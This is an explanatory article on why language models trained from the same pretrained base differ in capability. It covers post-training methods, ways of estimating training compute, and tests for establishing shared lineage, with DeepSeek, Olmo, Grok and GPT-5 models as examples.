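# Capability differences among models built on the same pretrained base

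## Pretraining, post-training and training compute

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and developers build one in stages. Pretraining is the first stage and usually the largest. In it, the network learns to predict what comes next in trillions of words of web pages, books and program code. The result is a pretrained base, or base model. Further training turns the base into something people can use, such as a chatbot or a model that works through hard problems at length. A developer can train several models from the same base, and the resulting models are siblings. Siblings share the same pretraining data and usually have the same size and architecture, but their scores on tests of mathematics or programming can differ widely.

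The Olmo 3 family is a convenient example because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of model made from one base with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), the smaller of the family's two sizes. Olmo 3 Think writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly and briefly. Olmo 3 RL-Zero went straight from the base to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), without the usual stages in between.

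### What a base model can do

Before training, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token. This reduces the loss, a measure of error equal to the average of −log p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the network assigned to the actual next token.

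The pretraining objective doesn't reward correct answers as such. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) gives the example of a textbook that prints a question, then a wrong answer, then an explanation of the mistake. Good textbooks do this, and the paper reports such passages in an open pretraining corpus, including one on a common mistake in applying supply and demand. A base model trained on enough of these pages may continue a multiple-choice question with a wrong option and a note on why it is wrong, which is a perfectly good prediction of text.

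Testers partly get around this with few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved problems before the question so that the likeliest continuation is another solution. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives results for the base of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model with openly available parameters. The base solved 89.3% of the school problems in GSM8K with eight solved examples, and 61.6% of the competition problems in MATH with four. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, it scored 65.2% with no examples. For multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the developers compared the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers instead of having it write one. The correct answer was the most probable for 87.1% of MMLU questions.

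Chan and colleagues hold that a base model's few-shot scores measure a by-product of text prediction, not attempts to be right. This seems correct for failures. A base model that gets a problem wrong may lack the ability, or may have continued the text in some other plausible way, so a low score is poor evidence that the ability is missing. But a model is unlikely to get nearly nine in ten word problems right by accident, so a high score is decent evidence that it has the ability in some form.

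### The later stages

Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and then mid-trained on 100 billion, less than 2% as many, from a mixture rich in mathematics, code and questions with answers. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Mid-training overlaps with "continued pretraining", though *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reserves that name for further training on one domain with no effort to preserve the original mix of data.

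For anyone comparing models built on the same base, the contents of the mid-training mixture matter more than its name. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and traces of step-by-step reasoning in Olmo 3's mid-training to prepare the model for later training. Tu and colleagues cite experiments in which making instruction data around 1% of the training samples greatly reduced the instruction tuning needed later. A "base" model may therefore already have some of the capabilities that one would otherwise credit to post-training.

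Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) traces the term to OpenAI, which made it prominent with the release of GPT-4 in 2023, and sorts the methods into supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers. In a typical record reproduced by Chan and colleagues, the request is to explain introductory university statistics as if to a child, and the answer starts from a big bag of coloured sweets. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but special markers, which ordinary pretraining text is not expected to contain, show where the request and the answer begin. Only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. Because a good answer follows the answer marker in every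 record, a good answer becomes the most likely continuation. DeepSeek-AI tuned DeepSeek-V3 on 1.5 million records and went through them twice.

Preference tuning needs two answers to the same request and a judgement, by a person or another model, of which is better. Both answers to the statistics request might be accurate, for instance, while one of them rambles. Training then increases

log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer),

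which makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct had about 260,000 such pairs, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), and its developers adjusted the lengths of the answers to encourage brevity. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 took a longer route: human comparisons trained a separate reward model, whose scores then steered reinforcement learning.

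Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards scores a model's answers with a test instead of a judge. For some of the mathematics problems in DeepSeek-V3's training, the model had to write its final answer in a box so that a rule could compare it with the known result. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, samples several attempts at one problem and gives attempt i, with reward r_i, the "advantage"

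A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose one of four attempts is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73 for the right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempt more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem, so the method requires a model that already succeeds sometimes. Reasoning training, in which a model learns to write long chains of reasoning before it answers, usually works this way. A well-known example is DeepSeek-R1, which was trained from the same pretrained base as DeepSeek-V3.

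Distillation is training on another model's outputs. DeepSeek-AI generated the reasoning examples for DeepSeek-V3's instruction tuning with the help of an internal R1 model, and tested the effect of such data on an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5. Its score rose from 74.6% to 83.2% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 31.1% to 37.4% on the programming test LiveCodeBench. Its average answer on MATH-500 also grew from 769 tokens to 1,510. More recent recipes distil within a single family. Lambert describes developers who train a set of specialist teachers from one shared model, each for its own domain, and then distil them all into one student. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra are among the models made this way.

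A model can skip some training stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* covers 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base, three successive versions of Think (after instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning), three versions of Instruct, and six RL-Zero models whose only post-training was reinforcement learning.

### Training compute and inference compute

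Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The count normally covers the final training run and leaves out the experiments that led up to it. The research group Epoch AI uses the term this way. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, likewise recommends leaving out abandoned branches of training.

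A rule of thumb gives the number from two facts about a model. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the pass costs 2 operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much. That makes 6 operations per parameter per token, or

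C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used this estimate, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still starts from the same factor of 6. The short form omits part of the cost of attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. The omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the rule and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, a difference of about 6%.

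The word "active" matters for DeepSeek-V3. It is a mixture-of-experts model: most of its 671 billion parameters sit in separate blocks, the experts, and in each layer of this type a token passes through one shared expert and only 8 of the 256 others. About 37 billion parameters do the work for any one token. Pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

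Using the total parameter count by mistake gives a figure 18 times too high. As a rough check, dividing the compute estimate by the 2.664 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek-AI reports for pretraining gives 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. That is about a third of a comparable chip's peak speed at 16-bit precision, or a sixth at the 8-bit precision used for much of the arithmetic. Erben and colleagues report that language-model training typically reaches 20% to 60% of peak, so the estimate is at least roughly the right size.

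Inference compute is the arithmetic used when a trained model answers. Because there is no backward pass, it is roughly two FLOP per active parameter for each token, or 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token for DeepSeek-V3. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 7.4 × 10^13 FLOP, a chain of reasoning ten times as long takes at least ten times as much, and 64 attempts at the same question take 64 times as much. These amounts are tiny compared with training compute, but they recur with every question and can differ greatly between models built on the same base. In the distillation experiment on DeepSeek-V2.5, answers to MATH-500 roughly doubled in length, and some of the 8.6-point gain may have come from the extra reasoning.

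### What a comparison of siblings isolates

Sibling models start from the same parameters, so nothing that went into those parameters, including pretraining compute (3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3), can explain a difference in their scores. Neither can any measurement of the base itself, such as pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The difference in scores has to come from the later training (including anything that distillation brought in from outside), the inference compute each model uses, or the way the tester ran the tests.

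This argument applies only to the gap between the sibling models, not to their overall level of ability. Both may owe most of their ability to the base, and Erben and colleagues judge that the later techniques work only after enough pretraining. The same post-training on a weaker base might have produced a much smaller gap. The possible causes of the gap also depend on where the siblings branch off. The Olmo 3 models all branch off after mid-training, so mid-training is part of what they share. If one of them had received an extra round of it, that round would be a possible cause.

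The capability gaps are striking because the later stages can take so little compute. DeepSeek-AI puts the post-training of DeepSeek-V3 at 5,000 GPU-hours out of 2.788 million, under 0.2%. That ratio probably does not hold for the leading models of 2026. Lambert reproduces an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining fell from 67% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. These shares cover the two companies' whole workload and do not give the split for any single model, but the shift is large enough to justify counting the later compute separately for each pair of models that share a base.

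Some laws use training compute to decide which models are subject to extra requirements. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Such a rule may treat models built on the same base alike because their training compute is nearly the same, even if their capabilities differ widely.

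## How to establish that two models share a base

The gap between two models' scores isolates the effect of later training only if both models started from the same parameters. The best evidence of this is a statement by the developer in a technical report or model card. DeepSeek-AI, for instance, names the base of DeepSeek-V3 as the starting point of DeepSeek-R1. Such a statement can also give the stage at which the models branched off, which outsiders can rarely work out. The wording needs a close reading, because a developer who writes that one model "builds on" another may mean that it has the same starting parameters, the same recipe or just the next version number.

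If a developer says that two models share a base and also releases the base's weights, anyone can check the claim. Without a claim they can trust, outsiders can still compare the weights of two open models directly. For closed models, they have only much weaker, indirect evidence, such as the tokenizer, knowledge cutoff, price and speed.

### Comparing weights

Developers set a network's weights to random numbers before pretraining. Two networks with different random starts end up with unrelated weights, even if they learn from the same data. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact in a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that the two models began from independent random initialisations.

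The test works because the hidden units in a layer, which compute its intermediate values, have no natural order. Shuffle the units along with their connections and the network computes exactly the same thing. So if two models are unrelated, unit 17 of one has no reason to resemble unit 17 of the other more than unit 4,000. The researchers match each unit in a layer of model A with a similar unit in model B, one to one, and measure how well the matching preserves the original numbering:

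r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units in the layer and π(i) is the number of the unit in B that matches unit i in A. If every unit matches its own counterpart, all the differences are zero and r = 1. For unrelated models the matching is a random shuffle and r is close to 0. Each layer's r gives a p-value, the probability of so orderly a match by chance, and the test combines the p-values of all the layers into one.

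Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and all 69 had extremely small p-values. They included pairs with Llemma, a mathematics model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. The test also linked Miqu, a 70-billion-parameter model leaked from Mistral, to Llama 2 70B. To check for false positives, the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starting weights, and the test did not link them.

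A p-value shows whether two models are related but is a poor guide to how far apart they have moved. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, offer a score that gives a rough idea of the distance. In the simplest case, each layer contains a block with two weight matrices, one leading in and one leading out, and the method multiplies them: M = W_out W_in. Training gives this product a component along the identity matrix in every network of this type, related or not, so the method subtracts it:

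R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I,

where I is the identity matrix, d its width and tr(M) the sum of M's diagonal entries. The score is the cosine similarity between the two models' versions of R, averaged over the layers. Identical models score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Compared with the base of Llama 2 7B, Meta's own chat version scored 0.995 and the chatbot Vicuna 0.996. Code Llama, which had long further pretraining, scored only 0.336. That is still far above seven independently trained models with the same architecture, none of which scored more than 0.0004.

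Both methods need access to the weights, and neither shows which model came first. Thakur and Khoury's score also requires the two models to have the same number of layers and the same width. A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the simple test of Zhu and colleagues by shuffling the hidden units after training. The shuffle turns W_in into P W_in and W_out into W_out Pᵀ, but it doesn't change the product M because PᵀP = I.

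Zhu and colleagues handle shuffling with a second test, which matches the units twice, using two different sets of their values on the same text, and checks that the matchings agree. This test doesn't guarantee exact p-values, but it works across architectures. They used it to identify which layers of Llama 3.1 8B the layers of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B derive from. Meta had made the smaller model by pruning the larger one, which means cutting parts out of it. The two are related, but they aren't siblings in the sense needed here, because the pruned network is a different size and had its own further training. A positive test therefore establishes common ancestry but doesn't show where the models branched off.

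### Signs that a closed model gives

Without the weights, a tester can still compare outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) gives two models the same prompts, counts how often they produce the same token, and compares that rate with the rates for unrelated control models. But similar output is an unreliable sign of a shared base. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama, which was built from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its next-token probabilities than the unrelated model Amber did.

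Shared training data can make models look as if they share a base when they don't. *TokenPrint* (2026) computes a fingerprint from a model's use of tokens, and models trained independently on identical data had more similar fingerprints (0.48) than models fine-tuned from one base (0.39). The method still put the true base among its top two candidates for each of five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so it is reasonable for shortlisting possible bases but poor for confirming that two models share one.

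The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, is more useful for ruling out a shared base than for confirming one. A base's first and last layers have an entry for each token in its vocabulary, so a developer who swaps the tokenizer has to retrain at least those layers. Developers often reuse a tokenizer for a new base, so a matching tokenizer is weak evidence that two models share a base.

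A model with a new knowledge cutoff may still be built on an old base, with the newer data added in mid-training. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates at which answer quality dropped. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, they found drops in February 2023 and December 2024, the second close to its declared cutoff of January 2025. They suggest that initial pretraining ended with data from early 2023 and that later training added a limited amount of newer text.

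Post-training also affects the measurement. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 share a base, but V3 had drops in September 2023 and July 2024, while R1 had only the second. V3 declined to answer 40% of the questions and R1 only 18%, which may account for much of the difference.

Similar speed is weak evidence that two models share a base, because speed depends on the hardware and serving software as well as the model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 takes as long per token as GPT-5.4, although larger models are often slower. OpenAI credits a redesign of the serving system, including one change that raised token generation speed by over 20%. Price is even weaker evidence, since a company can charge more for a better model even if it doesn't cost more to run.

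### Four kinds of related pair

Llama 2's chat version and Vicuna are the cleanest case because they share the same base, so nothing before post-training can explain a gap between them. Vicuna's developers tuned it on users' conversations with ChatGPT, so some of its ability may come from OpenAI's model. Vicuna still counts as a model built on the same base, but the compute used to tune it understates what went into the improvement.

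Extra mid-training makes it harder to attribute a capability gap to post-training. If a tester compares Llama 2's chat version with a chatbot built on Code Llama, the gap reflects the additional code as well as any difference in post-training. To separate the two effects, the tester would have to compare the bases directly or give both the same post-training. The extra training can also be large. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Llemma on another 750 billion, so by the 6ND rule about 27% of Llemma's next-token training came after Llama 2's. DeepSeek-V3.1 raises the same problem because it had extra pretraining on top of DeepSeek-V3's base.

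Sometimes a developer starts from a model that has already had post-training and trains it further, as with the successive versions of Olmo 3 Think. Comparing the final version with the one just before it measures what reinforcement learning added to a model that could already follow instructions and reason, not the effect of post-training as a whole. A small gap may only mean that the earlier stages had already produced most of the gain. When a second company does the further training, it is also easy to leave the first company's post-training out of the compute count.

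A smaller model distilled from a larger one is not its sibling if it started from separate weights, however closely it imitates its teacher. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments on small language models, distillation increased a student's agreement with its teacher by 1.4 percentage points, but the lineage score was 0.002, about the same as for unrelated models. A score gap between teacher and student mixes differences in size, pretraining and post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of post-training on a common base. The DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models can be mistaken for siblings of R1 because of their name, but they started from Alibaba's Qwen models and learned from R1's outputs, so their siblings are other Qwen models.

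### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of nine benchmarks, up from 56 for Grok 4.5. Better post-training may not explain the whole gain, because the company (formerly xAI) also gave Grok 4.6 a longer "supplemental training run" than Grok 4.5. That run used model-generated data on reasoning and technical concepts, high-quality engineering data and an improved optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). The company then applied supervised fine-tuning on examples regenerated by Grok 4.5, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks that require many steps.

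The supplemental run came before the fine-tuning, so it is best classed as mid-training. The five-point gain therefore comes from more mid-training, a better recipe, some distillation from Grok 4.5 and new reinforcement learning. SpaceXAI gives no figures that show how much each contributed.

Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 probably share a base, but this is an inference. SpaceXAI writes that Grok 4.6 "builds on" its predecessor and announces no new pretraining run. Grok 4.6 also has the same price that Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* gives for the earlier model, $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. There is little else to compare, because Grok 4.5 came out without a model card, a parameter count or a knowledge cutoff, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*.

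It is also uncertain where Grok 4.6 branched off. SpaceXAI's wording suggests that both models had a supplemental run, so SpaceXAI may have trained Grok 4.6 from an earlier base instead of continuing from Grok 4.5. A disclosure by Cursor, a coding-tool company that trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, offers a small clue. Cursor said that a snapshot of its code had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training, giving the model an advantage on Cursor's benchmark, and that it had removed the data for future models. If the data was removed for Grok 4.6, its training must have restarted from weights that predate the snapshot's use, because leaving data out of later training does not erase what a model has learned from it.

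### The GPT-5 series

Secondary reports are more confident about the lineage of OpenAI's models than the company's own statements justify. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* says the company had not trained a completely new base since GPT-4.5, but it quotes nobody from OpenAI saying so. The blog post *gpt 5.5 spud doesnt quite have the big model smell* (2026) attributes the same claim to OpenAI and adds that every model in between used one underlying base.

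In an interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman described a forthcoming model, codenamed Spud, as "a new base" and "a new pre-train". Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identifies Spud as GPT-5.5. This is good reason to treat GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as having different bases, but Brockman's description does not establish that the earlier models all shared one.

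Among the models supposed to share a base, the evidence is weakest for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5.2*, notes that the knowledge cutoff moved from 30 September 2024 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 to 31 August 2025 for GPT-5.2. OpenAI could have added the eleven months of newer text through a new pretraining run or through mid-training on the old base. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) does not mention the base. It lists a 40% price increase for input and output tokens, which would fit a larger model, but the only reason OpenAI gives is that GPT-5.2 is more capable. If the two models do share a base, they probably differ in mid-training as well as post-training.

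A common base is more plausible for GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 within four and a half months, and it seems unlikely that it did a new pretraining run for each one. This is still a guess based on the release schedule.

Neither a large nor a small benchmark gain establishes whether two models share a base. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, OpenAI reports a rise from 17.6% for GPT-5.1 to 52.9% for GPT-5.2, and the base may or may not have changed between them. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software, OpenAI reports a rise of less than a point, from 57.7% for GPT-5.4 to 58.6% for GPT-5.5, although the base almost certainly changed.

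## Counting the compute added after pretraining

Once two models are known to share a base, the next step is to work out how much training each received after pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are a good example because DeepSeek-AI has published the GPU-hours for both.

### The GPU-hours of DeepSeek-V3 and R1

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts V3's full training at 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5.576 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The supplement to DeepSeek-AI's 2025 *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, puts R1 at 147,000 hours, or $294,000.

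| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Relative to V3's total |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | 95.6% |
| V3: context extension | 119,000 | 4.3% |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 3.6% |
| Creating fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| R1 | 41,000 | 1.5% |

Context extension, which is further training on longer texts, raised the length V3 could handle to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. It almost certainly came before the two models branched off, since R1's fine-tuning used texts of up to 32,768 tokens. That makes the shared part 2.783 million hours. V3 then received another 5,000 hours and R1 another 147,000, about 29 times as many. R1's extra hours are about 5% of its own total of 2.93 million, and also about 5% of V3's total.

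It is less clear that all 147,000 hours should count toward R1. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base, and trained R1 separately from the same base. According to a newsletter Epoch AI wrote soon after R1's release in January 2025, DeepSeek-AI cleaned up some of R1-Zero's answers, included them in a small set of examples, and fine-tuned the base on that set before a new round of reinforcement learning. The 101,000 hours used for R1-Zero therefore did not train R1's weights, but they did produce some of its training data.

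R1's post-training compute falls from 5.3% of V3's total to under 2% if R1-Zero is excluded. The larger figure is better for most purposes, because DeepSeek-AI needed R1-Zero to make R1 the way it did. The smaller figure is closer to the compute a second developer would need if it already had the data.

V3's 5,000 hours are incomplete in a similar way. Some of V3's fine-tuning data came from an R1-series model, and 5,000 hours can hardly include that model's training. R1 also reused part of V3's fine-tuning data, so if each model's total included the compute behind the data it took from the other, some hours would be counted twice. The 29-fold difference fairly compares the two training runs, but it understates the compute that went into V3.

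### Why GPU-hours and FLOP give different shares

GPU-hours measure how long the chips were in use, and FLOP measure how much arithmetic they did. The two give similar figures for each stage's share of the compute if the chips do arithmetic at the same rate in every stage. That rate is much lower in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because the model has to generate its own training data.

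When a network trains on an existing text, it can process all the tokens at once. When it generates text, it must produce tokens one at a time, and the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters and stored intermediate results from memory. A few very long attempts can also delay a whole batch. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reduces that delay by interrupting unfinished attempts once enough others have finished to fill a batch, updating the model, and then resuming the interrupted attempts.

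Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes about 6, so generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic if the model trains on everything it writes. Generation can still use most of the chips. The largest reinforcement-learning job behind Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) used 4,864 chips, of which 4,096 (84%) generated attempts and 768 did the training. The split was more even for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the larger of Xiaomi's two models, where generation took 43.8% of the cost of reinforcement learning, training 43.5% and grading 12.7%.

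Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert between FLOP and dollars by assuming a utilisation rate, the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. They assume 15% to 35% for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, which suggests how uncertain the rate is.

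R1-Zero shows how much this can matter. Before DeepSeek-AI published its GPU-hours, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP from the design of the training: 8,000 steps, 1,024 questions per step, 64 attempts per question, 4,000 tokens per attempt, and 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token. That gives

8,000 × 1,024 × 64 × 4,000 × (37 × 10^9) × 8 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP,

or nearly a fifth of V3's pretraining. The estimate has to be too high. An H800 can do at most about 1.5 × 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit precision, so 101,000 hours at full speed would yield only 5.5 × 10^23.

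The discrepancy probably comes from the assumed number of attempts. Epoch AI took that figure from DeepSeek-AI's earlier work and called it the biggest source of uncertainty in the calculation. DeepSeek-AI's supplement describes a similar run on a smaller Qwen model that used 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question. If R1-Zero used the same numbers, the estimate falls by a factor of 128, to about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. That is 0.15% of V3's pretraining compute, while R1-Zero used 3.8% as many GPU-hours as V3's pretraining.

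The batch size is a guess, so the 0.15% estimate could easily be wrong. The published 101,000 GPU-hours imply an upper limit of 7 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 2% of pretraining, if the GPUs ran at 20% of peak 16-bit speed, the top of Denain and Wu's higher range. R1-Zero's share was therefore probably at most half as large in FLOP as in GPU-hours, and may have been many times smaller.

GPU-hours are the better unit for working out what a model cost. Legal thresholds use total FLOP, and converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires a separate rate for each training stage. Applying the FLOP per GPU-hour from V3's pretraining to R1's 147,000 GPU-hours would give about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is almost certainly too high.

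### What to include

The compute count should include every attempt the model generates, even those it never trains on, which an estimate based only on training tokens would miss. Microsoft AI's system first makes 16 attempts at a problem and drops the problem if the success rate is too high or too low. If the problem passes, the system makes 128 more attempts and checks the success rate again. Xiaomi also discards groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, because the model can't learn anything from them.

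The cost of grading depends on the type of task. DeepSeek-AI's rule-based checks for mathematics and code don't need a model in GPU memory, and its system runs them while the chips do other work. For many programming tasks, Xiaomi uses a model as the grader, which can inspect the code, run tests and compare several solutions to the same problem. Grading cost about $330,000, or 12.7% of the $2.6 million that Xiaomi spent on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro. That is more than DeepSeek-AI's total figure for R1. Training the grader adds a further cost, which a developer can spread over several models.

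Training on another model's answers takes little compute, but producing a model that can write good answers may take a lot. Late in R1's development, DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned the V3 base on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by an intermediate version of R1. Epoch AI estimates that this set contains roughly 6.4 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, two passes through it take about 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 0.1% of V3's pretraining compute. The reinforcement learning used to train the intermediate version took far more compute than this fine-tuning.

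The problem grows when there are many teachers. The student in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) learned from more than ten, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The student's last training run may be a small part of the total post-training compute, so a count that starts there could miss most of it.

It seems right to include the teachers' post-training compute in the student's total, but to count the base they all share only once. Similarly, when a company releases both a base model and a fine-tuned version, Denain and Wu count the base's compute once.

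Compute used by an outside teacher model is harder to count. DeepSeek-AI used the same 800,000 examples to train six smaller models built on Qwen and Llama bases. Adding R1's full 2.93 million GPU-hours to each model's total would count the same hours six times, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters would appear to have used more compute than R1. Leaving those hours out entirely would omit the teacher's contribution. Epoch AI raises the same question about large models that generate data for small ones but doesn't settle it. The least misleading solution is to list the teacher's compute separately from the student's total.

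The usual convention leaves out failed and exploratory runs, which can use much more compute than anything it includes. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. The figures for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

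DeepSeek-AI's figures follow the convention of leaving out preliminary work. V3's total excludes earlier research and tests of architectures, algorithms and data. R1's total of 147,000 GPU hours excludes the company's earlier trials of its methods on a model with 30 billion parameters, which used older A100 chips.

Some failed runs use the full-size model. In one reinforcement learning run of MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Xiaomi kept training the router, which sends each token to particular experts. Within 20 steps, the share of experts that received almost no tokens rose from 0.5% to 22%. Xiaomi used this result to decide to freeze the router for the final training, although the released model's weights include nothing from the failed run.

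Which runs to count depends on the purpose. To explain why one sibling scores higher than another, it makes sense to count the training that shaped the models, including that of their teachers. An estimate of what it took to discover the method also has to include the experiments. There is no natural way to divide those between two siblings, since a test of a new reward might have helped both. The same rule has to apply to both models, because comparing only the final run for V3 with a total for R1 that included every experiment would exaggerate the difference.

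### The changing share of post-training

Pretraining V3's base took more than 500 times as many GPU-hours as post-training. For R1, the ratio was about 19 to 1. These models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and post-training's share of compute was already growing.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most language models used to get about 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to use far more compute effectively in reasoning training. Epoch AI thinks a model trained with the new techniques could match an older model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, but warns that this factor rests on limited data and varies by benchmark.

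In the article's hypothetical example, which uses round numbers for GPT-4.5, the old approach takes $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The new techniques would match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million. Post-training's share rises from 1% to 9% even though spending on it hasn't changed, so a larger share doesn't necessarily mean that a developer did more post-training.

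GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI put its effort into post-training a smaller model. In its account, giving GPT-4.5 the same post-training would have been slower and more expensive, because a larger model takes longer to generate attempts at training tasks and OpenAI would have had to repeat many experiments at the larger scale. OpenAI also needed more good training tasks and was under pressure from competitors to release something soon.

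GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 don't share a base on this account, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of post-training. The comparison is still evidence against treating total training compute as a measure of capability, since GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. It is fairly weak evidence about the exact amounts, because OpenAI hasn't released the figures and Epoch AI presents the dollar amounts as an illustration. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

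In September 2025, Epoch AI judged that the rapid growth of post-training compute probably couldn't last "much more than a year". If post-training uses 1 unit of compute and pretraining uses 100, tripling post-training adds only 2% to the total. If both use 100, tripling post-training doubles the total. Epoch AI cites one estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months, which would take it from a hundredth of pretraining compute to equality in eight months. After that, a developer can keep up the pace only by expanding its total training compute almost as fast.

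This forecast fits reasonably well with SemiAnalysis's estimate that post-training and reinforcement learning made up 55% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's whole workload in late 2026. That share can't double, so further growth has to come mostly from more compute overall. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 is now out, but the prediction is hard to check without figures from OpenAI.

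### What developers disclosed in 2026

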